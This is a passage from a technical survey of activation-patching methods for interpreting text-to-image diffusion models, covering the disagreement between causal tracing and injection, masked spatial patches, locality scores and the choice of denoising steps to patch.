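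Butt and colleagues also found a problem with controls that add random noise of the same length as the real patch. At a few of the 4,096 image positions, the block's update is 120 to 160 times as long as at the median position. Setting the update to zero at the top 1% of positions (about 41) left the picture unchanged, although the researchers estimate that such positions can account for about 99% of the update's total squared length. A control matched only on total length could therefore add much more noise than usual to positions that normally change little. Matching the length separately at each position avoids this.

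### Why tracing and injection disagree

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt enters the U-Net only through the 16 cross-attention layers, so replacing the text in all of them is the same as changing the prompt. In the LocoGen experiments, replacing it in two or three layers could remove a style or change a fact. Basu and colleagues found most of the layers unimportant when they used causal tracing, but the layers can't be unimportant as a group, so this result can only mean that restoring most of them one at a time has little effect.

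The two results could both be true under a simple model in which the 16 layers supply evidence for Van Gogh's style, and the style appears when the total exceeds 0.5. In this model, layers 8 and 9 supply 0.3 each, and the other 14 supply 0.4 in total.

| Layers that receive "Van Gogh" | Total evidence | Style appears |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1.0 | yes |
| All except 8 | 0.7 | yes |
| All except 8 and 9 | 0.4 | no |
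| Only 8 | 0.3 | no |
| Only 8 and 9 | 0.6 | yes |

Tracing restores one layer while 15 others stay corrupted, and in this model no single layer can outweigh the rest. Injection takes the style away from a few layers, and losing it in layers 8 and 9 is enough to remove it from the image. Neither paper reports the case in the last row.

The 2024 paper says that tracing measures indirect effects and LocoGen measures direct effects. This distinction doesn't explain the disagreement, because in both experiments the intervention changes what one or more layers contribute, and all later layers respond. The direction of the patch and the number of layers patched matter more. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Zhang and Nanda's finding that the results of patching language models can change substantially with the method and the metric. Both differ between these two experiments.

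The tracing experiment also compares unlike components. A cross-attention layer outputs a mixture of text values, so the donor's picture affects that output only through the attention map. Self-attention layers and residual blocks can pass on much more of the picture. Basu and colleagues use layer names that match those in the Diffusers software library, where a residual block returns its input plus its own update, while an attention layer returns only the update. If they copied what each component returns, restoring a residual block replaced the entire main activation at that point, but restoring a cross-attention layer replaced only one addition to it. Residual blocks would then score higher even if they contributed no more information about the prompt.

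LocoGen has the opposite limitation. It tests only cross-attention, so it could not have found an important residual block.

Guidance may have added to the difference, because it fully amplifies LocoGen's changes but may not have amplified Basu and colleagues' restorations. Losing this amplification would have particularly disadvantaged cross-attention layers, because they mostly supply prompt information, which is what guidance amplifies.

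Tracing also uses a different measure. It requires the restored picture to match the whole caption well enough to pass a threshold, whereas LocoGen's search for styles and objects uses a lower match as its signal, which damage can also produce.

The example pictures don't contradict each other either. For style, Basu and colleagues show a failed restoration at the last cross-attention layer of the third down block, which is layer 6 counting from 1, while LocoGen's window in the nearly identical Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts at layer 8. For objects, the failed example is at layer 1, and LocoGen's window starts at layer 6.

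These results can be partly reconciled, because a few cross-attention layers can be necessary for an attribute even though no single one is sufficient to restore it. Published results don't show whether those few layers are sufficient together, or how much of the other layers' effect comes from the donor's picture.

### An experiment that would decide it

The two-part experiment would use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of Monet". Every run of a pair would use the same noise.

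1. For every window of one to five neighbouring cross-attention layers, give the window the Monet prompt and all other layers the Van Gogh prompt. Then swap the two prompts. There are $16+15+14+13+12 = 70$ windows, so this takes 140 images per pair.
2. Patch the output of each of the 70 layers separately, in both directions, once with stored and once with recomputed donors. For residual blocks, copy only the update. This takes another 280 images per pair.

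In the second part, each branch's activation comes from the same branch of the donor run. Every picture gets separate scores for Van Gogh's style and Monet's, so that merely damaging the picture doesn't count as success. Generating all 42,000 images takes about two and a half days on one processor at five seconds per image, and somewhat longer with the extra calls needed to recompute donors.

If layers 8 and 9 restore Van Gogh's style when all the other layers receive the Monet prompt, a small set of layers is sufficient, and tracing missed it because it restored only one layer at a time. If they don't restore the style, but giving them the Monet prompt still removes it, they are necessary but depend on other layers.

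The second part would show what the remaining layers contribute. If a residual block restores the style with a stored donor but not with a recomputed one, its effect comes mainly from the donor's picture. If it restores the style with both, the block also passes on information from the prompt, which may have entered at an earlier cross-attention layer. With a recomputed donor, the first self-attention layer must have no effect, so patching it also tests the code.

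## Restricting a patch to one region of the image

Copying a layer's activation at every image position can show that the layer carries the colour red, but not whether the positions on the bicycle are the ones that carry it. To find out, the experimenter copies the donor's activation at some positions and keeps the recipient's everywhere else:

$$h' = m \odot h_{\text{donor}} + (1-m)\odot h_{\text{recipient}}$$

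The mask $m$ is 1 at positions where the patch applies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies every channel at a position by the mask's value there. A mask of zeros must reproduce the unpatched image, and a mask of ones must reproduce the image produced by the unrestricted patch, so both are useful tests of the code.

Outside the mask, $h_{\text{recipient}}$ should be the activation that the current run computes. *ActErase* uses a formula of the same form for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but as printed it fills the unmasked part with activations saved from an earlier run on the recipient prompt. If the current latents differ from those in the earlier run, the patch also changes the area outside the mask.

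Text keys and values have no image positions, so a spatial mask can't be applied to them directly. To give one region a different prompt, the experimenter can compute a cross-attention layer's output twice, once with each prompt's keys and values, and blend the two outputs with the mask. Within that layer the restriction is exact, because the output at each image position depends only on that position's query and the text keys and values.

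### From pixels to grid cells

People usually draw masks in pixels, but layers work on coarser grids. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels:

| Model and layer | Grid | Pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, highest resolution | 64 × 64 | 8 × 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, middle levels | 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, lowest resolution | 8 × 8 | 64 × 64 |
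| SDXL Turbo, lowest resolution | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 |
| FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, all blocks | 32 × 32 | 16 × 16 |

Suppose an apple fills a square of 96 by 96 pixels, starting 160 pixels from the top and left edges. It covers exactly 144 cells of the finest Stable Diffusion grid and 36 of FLUX's 1,024 positions. On the 8 by 8 grid, it fills one cell completely, two by half and one by a quarter. Patching all four cells affects an area 1.8 times the size of the apple. Patching only cells that are more than half full leaves one cell, which covers 44% of the apple. Mask values of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 match the apple's area exactly, but the fractional values average the activations of two runs, and neither run would necessarily produce that average. The same outline therefore selects different parts of the image at different layers, so a comparison of layers should list the area patched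 in each.

Positions in the grid correspond to positions in the image in both kinds of model. In a U-Net, convolutions keep neighbouring positions together. FLUX's blocks have no convolutions, but when *ToMA* (2025) clustered FLUX's hidden states and coloured each cluster, the result already resembled the target image. *ToMA* attributes this mainly to rotary position embeddings, which encode each token's place in the grid.

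### Where the mask comes from

The most direct way to make a mask is to finish generating the clean image and run a segmentation program on it. This gives a sharp outline, but the program can miss an object or include too much, so someone should check the masks by eye.

Cross-attention maps can provide a mask without a separate program. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) enlarged the maps for one word to the size of the image, added them up over all heads, layers and steps, and kept the pixels whose total exceeded a set fraction of the maximum. To test the method on Stable Diffusion 2.0, they outlined the objects in 200 images by hand and computed the intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together. With a cut-off of 0.4, the average IoU on realistic prompts was 64.8% for 80 common kinds of object. A mask of the whole image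 scored 20.4%, and the best of the trained segmentation models scored 84.0%.

Two masks of the same size with an IoU of 60% share three quarters of their area. A patch through such a mask would miss a quarter of the apple, and a quarter of its cells would cover the background. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026), which displays these maps step by step, warns that they are not ground-truth object masks. Choosing which heads to use may help. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses selected heads instead of averaging over all of them.

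The mask also depends on which word's attention map it comes from. Tang and colleagues found that adjectives attend too broadly. On average, an adjective's map covered 77.6% of its noun's map, while the noun's covered 62.4% of the adjective's. The mask for a red bicycle should therefore come from "bicycle". Maps for related objects, such as "giraffe" and "zebra", had an average IoU of 46.7%, compared with 22.9% for unrelated pairs, so a giraffe mask may include much of the zebra.

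A hand-drawn box needs no model and can include a margin for small movements, but it also includes some background. *ActErase* instead derives its mask from activations. It selects places where an importance score is high for an unrelated prompt and even higher for the prompt with the unwanted concept. This mask may not follow the visible object.

### Objects that have not formed or do not line up

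The apple is not yet visible at the first step, so the mask is taken from the finished image. If the sampler is deterministic, this mask reliably marks where the apple will appear in the unpatched run, but the patched run may turn out differently. When Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tried to delete objects in *One-Step is Enough*, a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the image. The experimenter should therefore also segment the patched image and report how much of the object is still inside the mask.

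An attention map from a single early step is a poor substitute because attention to the shape words, in the small models of Wang and colleagues, became more localised between steps 0 and 12. Other activations contain the layout sooner. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations from the first step to predict outlines of the objects in a prompt. At that step, the model's prediction of the final image still showed nothing recognisable.

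The donor and recipient may also put the object in different places. Surkov and colleagues handled this in one of their comparison methods by adding the donor's update inside the donor's mask $m_D$ and subtracting the recipient's inside its own mask $m_R$. At full strength, if $u_D$ and $u_R$ are the updates that a block makes in the two runs, the new update is

$$u' = u_R + m_D \odot u_D - m_R \odot u_R$$

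Where the masks overlap, this equals $u_D$, an ordinary masked patch. Where only the donor has an object, the block adds both updates, and where only the recipient has one, it adds nothing, neither of which resembles a normal run. Copying the donor's activation over the combined area of the two masks avoids this, since the donor's background then fills the area where the recipient's object would have been.

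If the donor's apple and the recipient's apple are in different places, moving an activation from one to the other would match the objects, but the activation would still encode its original position. Surkov and colleagues report that linear classifiers could recover the grid position from the activations entering four of SDXL Turbo's blocks with 95.6% to 99.4% accuracy, even though the model has no position embeddings for the image.

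### How a local patch spreads

Cross-attention and feed-forward layers process each image position separately, so they don't spread a patch's effect to other positions. A 3 by 3 convolution spreads it one cell in every direction, or 8 pixels at Stable Diffusion 1.5's highest resolution and 64 at its lowest. The U-Net's group normalisation uses averages over the whole grid, so a patch slightly changes the values at every position. Self-attention can carry the effect to any position in a single layer, and joint attention can also carry it there through the text tokens. Later calls of the denoiser spread it further because they start from the altered latent.

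An experimenter can block the route through the latent by resetting the latent outside the mask to its unpatched values after each step. If the apple still changes colour, the effect did not require a change in its surroundings. Because the reset keeps the latent outside the mask unchanged, this run can't show how local the patch's effect would be without it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, measured when a diffusion model needs to exchange information between distant parts of an image. They used DiT-XL, a transformer that generates an image from a class label such as "golden retriever", and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In both, they limited each image token's attention to other image tokens within a radius of $r$ cells. They compared the restricted model's prediction with the original's on the same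 latent. A large difference means the original model relied on information from further away.

In DiT-XL, with noise levels running from 1 (pure noise) to 0, the difference stayed large near 0.2 even for wide windows, but shrank quickly as $r$ increased at both ends of the trajectory. In Stable Diffusion 3, the difference was concentrated close to pure noise. The difference between predictions with and without the condition peaked at about the same noise levels.

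They also generated whole images. With $r = 3$ throughout, a window of 112 by 112 pixels, DiT-XL produced small dogs merged smoothly into one another instead of one large dog. Using full attention between noise levels 0.2 and 0.7, and the window elsewhere, preserved a coherent dog better than the reverse. When they moved a shorter interval of full attention along the trajectory, the results were best with its centre near 0.4. The single-step difference was greatest at a lower noise level, 0.2. Zhang and colleagues interpret this mismatch as DiT-XL doing long-range computation at steps where it is no longer necessary for the final image. For Stable Diffusion 3, both kinds of test showed that full attention mattered most at the start of sampling.

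This suggests that a masked patch in Stable Diffusion 3 is most likely to affect the rest of the picture at the first steps. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction was incomplete. With $r = 3$, information can cross DiT-XL's 16 cells in five layers, and in Stable Diffusion 3 the text tokens could still exchange information with the whole image. Some of the difference may also come from running the models with an attention pattern they weren't trained with.

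### Information about an object outside the object

Even a perfect outline may not contain the information the experimenter is looking for. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which takes images as input instead of generating them, to count black squares and rectangles, and then patched it. One clean image had a square and a rectangle, and the corrupted image had only the square.

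Copying the rectangle's token from the clean run into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the square's token had the same effect, although the square was present in both images. By then, the square's token contained some information about the number of objects. In the final layers, patching object tokens had no effect, even though a linear classifier could read the count from them with over 90% accuracy. The transfer was also imprecise. In an image with three objects, the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang found these patterns across 20 pairs of images.

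A masked patch on a bicycle could likewise carry information about the wall behind it, or about the whole scene. It could also miss information about the bicycle that is stored outside the mask. In a test of vision-language models, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped the tokens of a left and a right square to see whether the model would then mix up which was on the left. Swapping only the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with the strips of background around them did. In CLIP's image encoder, *Where To Look?* (2026) measured how strongly each token causally affected the image's match with a description and how much the token overlapped the described object. Over 100 samples, the correlation between the two was only 0.062.

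All three results come from networks that produce one output for the whole image. A denoiser predicts the noise at every position, so its last-layer activations on the bicycle can't be inert as Huang and Chang's were, but those in its middle layers could be. Patching everything *except* the bicycle is a simple way to check whether the rest of the image holds the same information.

### Masked interventions on diffusion models

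Surkov and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four steps. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned vectors called features, on four of the model's transformer blocks. Their benchmark, RIEBench, has 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, such as changing an object, a colour or a background. In one pair, the recipient prompt is "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the donor prompt replaces "bunny" with "pig".

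Both runs started from the same noise, and a segmentation program outlined the pig and the bunny. The researchers added the strongest pig features inside the pig's outline and, for most categories, subtracted bunny features inside the bunny's. They used CLIP to measure how closely the result matched the donor prompt and LPIPS to measure how much the picture changed overall. For a given amount of change, transferring features gave a better match than transferring individual neurons or whole updates in every category except deleting objects. But transferring whole updates, the method in the equation above and the closest to a masked patch, was also highly effective.

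These results apply to favourable cases, because the researchers inspected the examples and kept only those where the relevant things were visible and correctly masked. The CLIP and LPIPS scores also cover the whole image, so they don't show how much of the change fell outside the masks.

Tinaz and colleagues used a mask to choose an object's position. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they added apple features in one quadrant of Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations and removed them from the other three. When they intervened at early steps, the apples appeared in the chosen quadrant. This intervention is stronger than a masked patch because it also suppresses the object elsewhere.

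Studies of transformers have used masks less often. Surkov and colleagues found that features from block 18 of FLUX.1 [schnell] could alter its pictures, but they did not run their benchmark on FLUX. Mazur and colleagues trace a feature's causes at single positions in FLUX, but they intervene by scaling the feature at every position. It is therefore unclear why their red features turned the blue cup red in "a red apple and a blue cup". Amplifying the features only on the apple would show whether the colour spreads from there or the cup's own positions respond to the same features.

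### A locality score

To measure how far a patch stays within its region, let $x$ and $x'$ be the unpatched and patched pictures and $M$ the set of pixels inside the mask:

$$D_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}|x'_p-x_p|, \qquad D_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N-|M|}\sum_{p\notin M}|x'_p-x_p|, \qquad L = \frac{D_{\text{in}}}{D_{\text{in}}+D_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, and the difference at each pixel is the sum over its three colour channels, so it is at most 765. $L$ is 1 if nothing changes outside the mask and 0.5 if both areas change equally.

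Suppose a bicycle covers 5% of the picture, and a patch changes its pixels by 60 on average and the other pixels by 5. Then $L = 60/65 \approx 0.92$, which suggests a very local effect. But the bicycle contributes $0.05 \times 60 = 3$ to the average change of the whole picture and the background contributes $0.95 \times 5 = 4.75$, so 61% of the total change lies outside the mask. A report should give both $L$ and the share of the total change outside the mask.

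Surkov and colleagues measured changes of this kind by strengthening or reversing one feature at a time, in proportion to how active it already was at each position. They counted a pixel as outside only if the feature was inactive there, so all the change outside comes from spreading. The values of $L$ below follow from their averages for the strongest reversal:

| Block of SDXL Turbo | Change inside | Change outside | $L$ |
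|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148.2 | 116.0 | 0.56 |
| mid.0 | 69.2 | 32.2 | 0.68 |
| up.0.0 | 105.3 | 38.4 | 0.73 |
| up.0.1 | 125.0 | 26.8 | 0.82 |

(The caption of the published table gives the two columns in the opposite order, but the paper's text says that the up blocks' features have more effect inside the active area, which fits only this order.)

Reversing features in the earliest of the four blocks changed the background nearly as much as the target area, while reversing them in the last block mostly affected the target area. This is consistent with changes in earlier blocks having more layers to spread through, and with the paper's finding that the first block controls composition and the last controls colour and texture. The reversal gave each feature the opposite sign and about nine times its usual strength, so an ordinary patch may spread less.

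### Controls for the region

A high locality score doesn't prove that the mask confined the effect. If the prompts differ only in "red" and "blue", patching the *whole* image may also change little except the bicycle. Suppose that patch changes the bicycle by 62 and the background by 6, so that $L$ is 0.91. The masked patch in the example above scored 0.92, so nearly all of its locality came from the choice of prompts. Other masks test other explanations:

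| Mask | If it changes the bicycle's colour as much as the original mask does |
|---|---|
| The same shape, moved to the wall | the bicycle's positions have no special role |
| Random cells with the same total area | the number of patched cells may matter more than their place |
| Everything except the bicycle | the surroundings can also supply the colour |

Both the moved mask and the random mask are worth running. Scattered cells have recipient activations on all sides, so later layers may average away their patched values more easily than those of a solid block. The moved mask keeps the shape but may land on an unusual part of the picture. In FLUX, either mask could include one of the few positions where Butt and colleagues found extremely long update vectors, so the experimenter should repeat each control with several placements and report the size of the change in activation.

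*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) shows why a control of equal size is useful. In Stable Diffusion 3, suppressing the tokens that received the most attention changed the picture about six times as much as suppressing the same number of random tokens, so the effect was specific to those tokens. However, removing the single most-attended token did not make the pictures match their prompts less closely.

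### Edges and attributes without a region

At the edge of a mask, neighbouring cells come from two different runs. If the donor's wall is slightly darker, the patched picture may have a visible line around the bicycle, or later steps may smooth the line by changing both sides. *PosBridge* (2025) describes a related problem in FLUX.1 Fill, a model that fills in part of an image. Content from reference pictures next to the editable region leaked into it, so the method moves those pictures to the corners.

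Extending the mask into plain background puts the seam where it does less damage. A gradual edge also softens the seam, but it produces averaged activations, as a fractional mask does. When computing $L$, the experimenter can leave out a band around the edge that is at least one cell wide in the coarsest patched layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, one such cell could be 64 pixels wide, which is most of the width of the apple in the earlier example.

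Some attributes, such as style, have no outline in the image. Tinaz and colleagues treat style as a property of the whole image and add its features at every position. But parts of a style can be local. In Surkov and colleagues' examples, a tiger-texture feature applied over a pirate's face changed the face. To study Van Gogh's style, an experimenter could patch a quarter, half and then all of the image, and score the patched and unpatched parts separately. If only the patched part looks painted, the layer supplies brushwork locally. If patching a quarter restyles the whole image, either the layer carries a signal for the whole image or later layers spread the style.

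Counts and relations such as "above" involve several objects, so a mask for these should cover all the objects. Given the result with the background strips, it should also cover the space between them.

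## Choosing which denoising steps to patch

Basu and colleagues restored each layer at every denoising step. If the patch succeeds, the layer matters at some point in the trajectory, but the experiment doesn't show when. The layer might place the bicycle in the first five steps and have no influence afterwards. To find out when it matters, the experimenter has to patch only some of the steps, and the result depends on which steps they patch together.

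### Five schedules

| Steps patched | What a successful patch shows | What the schedule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | the component can change the attribute | the timing, and opposite effects at different steps that cancel |
| One step | that step is enough by itself | anything that neighbouring steps also supply |
| A window of neighbouring steps, moved along the run | those steps are enough together | effects spread over more steps than the window covers |
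| The first $k$ steps | the change survives the unpatched steps that follow | how long the component stays active after step $k$ |
| Step $k$ to the end | a change starting at step $k$ is not too late | what the component did before step $k$ |

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses a first-$k$ schedule in a language model. It keeps the layer fixed and patches generation step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on up to step 4. Each of these steps produces a new token, whereas each denoising step refines the same picture, so the schedule can be applied to diffusion models but the results may not transfer.

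Patching one step at a time can have no visible effect at any step, even when the component determines the result. Suppose the recipient prompt contains "red" and the donor prompt "blue", and a cross-attention layer supplies the bicycle's colour at steps 6 to 14 of a 50-step run, counting from 1. All nine steps count equally, and the bicycle takes the colour that the layer supplied at most of them. Patching any one of these steps leaves the bicycle red, while patching five or more turns it blue.

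| Steps patched | Steps supplying blue | Steps supplying red | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single step | 0 or 1 | 8 or 9 | red |
| 5–9 | 4 | 5 | red |
| 8–12 | 5 | 4 | blue |
| 1–9 | 4 | 5 | red |
| 1–10 | 5 | 4 | blue |
| 10–50 | 5 | 4 | blue |
| 11–50 | 4 | 5 | red |
| All 50 | 9 | 0 | blue |

A sweep of 50 single-step patches shows no effect on colour, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the layer has no role in it. Five-step windows succeed if they start anywhere from step 6 to step 10, and together these windows cover exactly the steps at which the layer is active. The first-$k$ and from-$k$ schedules both change their result at step 10, in the middle of the active period, so they show when the outcome changes but not when the layer starts or stops contributing.

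A graded measure of colour might detect the small shift from a single-step patch, but if later steps completely undo that shift, no measure of the finished picture will detect it.

### How similar neighbouring steps are

Real models repeat much of their computation from step to step. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded what the mid-block cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds at six points, ten steps apart. They fitted a linear rule to predict each activation from the one recorded ten steps earlier. The rule explained 67% of the variance at the later points, and adjacent steps are presumably even more alike.

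Similar activations need not have similar effects, since later layers may use the same activation differently at another noise level. Removing steps tests their effects more directly. In *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of the Unet in Diffusion Models*, Prasad, Chen and colleagues (2023) used one noise prediction to jump over several steps, and set blocks or skip connections to zero over chosen ranges of steps. They found enough redundancy in GLIDE, a text-to-image model, to cut generation time by about 27% with minimal loss of quality. If neighbouring steps can make up for a missing one, they can probably also outweigh a single step that supplies the wrong colour.

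Yeung and colleagues also tested their method by switching the prompt at a chosen step and checking whether they could identify that step from the features that changed most. A patching study can validate its schedule in the same way before applying it to a component whose timing is unknown.

In components that carry the image, patching in stored activations over a late window of steps can transfer a colour from the donor's nearly finished picture. Timing experiments on these components should therefore include recomputed donors.

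### Layout, style and texture

Tinaz and colleagues compared interventions at three stages of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They added or removed learned features in the mid block rather than patching whole activations. Time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image).

| Stage | Moving an object to a chosen quadrant | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
| Early, $t$ from 1 to 0.6 | works | changes the composition but doesn't produce the style |
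| Middle, $t$ from 0.6 to 0.2 | fails, and distorts the picture | works, and leaves objects in place |
| Final, $t$ from 0.2 to 0 | changes minor details | changes minor texture |

In one middle-stage example, the researchers tried to move a book to the top left. A teacup there turned into a book, while the large book that filled most of the scene stayed in place. So a region's content could still change after the layout had settled.

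An attribute can also be predictable before it is fixed. Tinaz and colleagues predicted object outlines from the first step's mid-block activations, and these overlapped the final outlines with an average IoU of about 0.26. Early interventions could still move the objects.

The three stages are less comparable than they appear in the table. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate features for different points in the run and matched the style features between them by the similarity of their word labels, so a failure at one stage may reflect a poor match. The final stage is also half as long as the others, and the evidence consists of example pictures, not success rates. Tinaz and colleagues needed strong interventions at the early stage, probably because skip connections and the unconditional branch let information bypass the mid block.

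The small two-shape models of Wang and colleagues follow a similar order. In a 14-step run, the relation head is active from step 0 and the shape head from about step 4 to step 8. This timing comes from attention maps, and the reported ablation scores for these heads don't distinguish between steps. Disabling each head only during its active steps, and then only outside them, would test whether the timing affects the image.

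### From prompt to image in FLUX

Mazur and colleagues traced what drove 20 image-side features in FLUX.1 [schnell] at each of the model's four denoising steps, and split the attribution between the text side and the image side. The text side's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last.

They repeated the analysis on two other models, choosing steps with the same proportion of noise. Flow models mix the image latent $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ as $(1-\nu)z_0 + \nu\epsilon$, where the noise fraction $\nu$ falls from 1 to 0 during denoising. The table gives the image side's average share, with the step number, counted from 0, in brackets.

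| Noise fraction | FLUX.1 [schnell], 4 steps | FLUX.1 [dev], 50 steps | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% (0) | 22.1% (0) | 8.5% (0) |
| about 0.75 | 71.4% (1) | 80.4% (19) | 31.0% (20) |
| about 0.5 | 88.9% (2) | 89.2% (33) | 43.8% (29) |
| about 0.25 | 94.6% (3) | 93.9% (42) | 63.9% (35) |

The two FLUX models are nearly identical from a noise fraction of 0.5 onwards. They differ at the start because of six features that are barely active in FLUX.1 [dev] at that point. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium changes in the same direction but depends on the text for longer. At a noise fraction of 0.25, 17.2% of its attribution still comes directly from the text embeddings, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models.

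These figures describe only what drives selected features, so Mazur and colleagues also tested the effect on the picture itself. They suppressed the text-side features for "cat" in FLUX.1 [schnell], using 12 prompts and three seeds. Suppressing them at the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, while suppressing them at the last two removed it from none. If the images are treated as independent, zero out of 36 is compatible with a true removal rate of up to about 10%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the first step from that of the second, although the image side's share rises from 10% to 71% between them.

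In one example, suppressing watercolour features also worked only at the first two steps. This seems to conflict with the finding of Tinaz and colleagues that style responds to intervention in the middle of the run. But the watercolour experiment removes a style specified in the prompt, while theirs adds a style to a picture already forming. Running both interventions on one model, over the same windows, would show whether the conflict is real.

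### Dating an attribute by switching the prompt

Sammani and colleagues add an attribute to the prompt partway through a run. This applies the from-$k$ schedule to the whole text condition, without patching a component. It shows how late an attribute can still enter the picture, but not which layer adds it.

They ran the test with 100 seeds per prompt pair and recorded the latest switch that still reached a given success rate. On a scale from 1 at the start of the run to 0 at the end, the latest switch that reached 50% success for accessories was at 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.41 in Stable Diffusion XL. Style, weather and time of day required an earlier switch.

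Switching the prompt mid-run to remove an attribute generally stopped working earlier than switching it to add one. A patching study that only injects new attributes may therefore overestimate how late existing ones can be removed.

Prompt switching is a useful reference for patching. If changing the whole prompt at step 40 can't turn the bicycle blue, a failed patch to a single text-reading layer at that step is weak evidence about that layer.

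### Why a late patch has little effect

Suppose an experimenter patches a layer at the last 10 of 50 steps and the bicycle stays red. The layer may be idle at those steps, the colour may already be fixed in the latent, or too few steps may remain for the change to develop.

To test whether the layer is idle, the experimenter holds the recipient's latent fixed at step 41 and computes three noise predictions: with the red prompt, with the blue prompt, and with the red prompt plus the patch from a recomputed donor. If switching prompts changes the prediction but the patch hardly does, the layer contributes little by itself at this step. If switching prompts also has almost no effect, the whole denoiser has stopped responding to the colour word. The experimenter then repeats the test at several of the ten steps.

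To test whether the latent already determines the colour, the experimenter copies the donor's latent into the recipient run before step 41 and finishes with the red prompt, without patching any layer. With a deterministic sampler, this is the same as generating with the blue prompt for 40 steps and then switching to red. If the bicycle turns red, the latent had not fixed the colour. If it stays blue, either the latent had fixed the colour or too few steps remained for the red prompt to change it.

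To distinguish between these two explanations, the experimenter can repeat the latent test from the same noise level but divide the remaining noise range into, say, 40 steps instead of ten. If the bicycle now turns red, ten steps were too few, and the original patch is worth retrying with the finer steps. If it stays blue, the colour is fixed for practical purposes. Each result needs to be compared with an unpatched run that uses the same steps, because finer sampling changes the picture by itself.

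Using finer steps doesn't enlarge the noise range that remains when patching starts. If a patch changes a flow model's predicted velocity by a constant $d$ from noise fraction $\nu$ onward, the final latent moves by $\nu \lVert d\rVert$, assuming the denoiser doesn't respond to the altered latent. At $\nu = 0.1$, this is a tenth as far as the same change would move it from pure noise.

Inspecting the partly denoised image is a poor substitute for these tests. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) presents a method that answers questions about the final image from the denoiser's activations. At every step tested, it was more accurate than a vision-language model given the image decoded at that step. So the activations can contain information about an attribute before it is visible. But the attribute may not be fixed at that point, as the moved objects in Stable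 Diffusion 1.4 show.

The failure of late suppression in FLUX.1 [schnell] fits all three explanations. By then, the text features had little influence on the traced image features, the cat had probably taken shape, and only two steps remained. Starting the same experiment at step 33 in FLUX.1 [dev] would leave 17 steps for a change to develop.

### Matching steps by noise level

The same step number can correspond to different noise levels in different samplers. The first half of the steps takes FLUX.1 [schnell] from a noise fraction of 1 to 0.5, but takes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only to about 0.75. Patching the first half of the steps in both models would therefore cover twice as much of the noise range in FLUX.1 [schnell].

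Flow models and older diffusion models also mix image and noise differently. To compare them, one can equate the ratio of the noise coefficient to the image coefficient:

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nu = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

An $\alpha_t$ of 0.1 corresponds to a noise fraction of 0.75, and an $\alpha_t$ of 0.5 corresponds to a noise fraction of 0.5. Tinaz and colleagues use boundaries at $t = 0.6$ and $t = 0.2$, which correspond to noise fractions of about 0.7 and 0.36 with Stable Diffusion 1.4's usual noise schedule.

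The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between models. Sammani and colleagues report that accessories reach 50% success at 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which suggests that the newer model commits earlier. The value of 0.46 corresponds to a noise fraction of about 0.59. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, their formula spaces the steps evenly. If that model uses the same schedule as the Medium model above, 0.53 corresponds to a noise fraction slightly above 0.75, and the newer model does commit earlier. But if 0.53 is already the noise fraction, the newer model commits slightly later. A report should therefore list the noise level at every patched step.

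Matching noise levels across models doesn't fully match their progress. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a lower image share at a noise fraction of 0.25 than FLUX.1 [schnell] has at 0.75. Experimenters can also use prompt switching as a reference point, placing patches relative to the step at which switching succeeds half the time.

The sampler can make it harder to tie a patch's effect to a single denoising step. Multistep versions of DPM-Solver++, for example, combine the current prediction with earlier ones, so a patch at one step also directly affects the next update.

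### Models with one to four steps

A one-step model has only one denoising step, so there is no patching schedule to choose. The sampler multiplies the change in the prediction by a fixed coefficient and the model is not called again, so the single-step effect fully determines the change in the final latent.

With four steps, the experimenter can test every combination, because there are only $2^4 - 1 = 15$. This includes combinations that a sliding window never covers, such as the first and last steps without the middle two. Testing every combination also shows directly whether two steps can replace each other, in which case patching either one alone has little effect but patching both has a large one.

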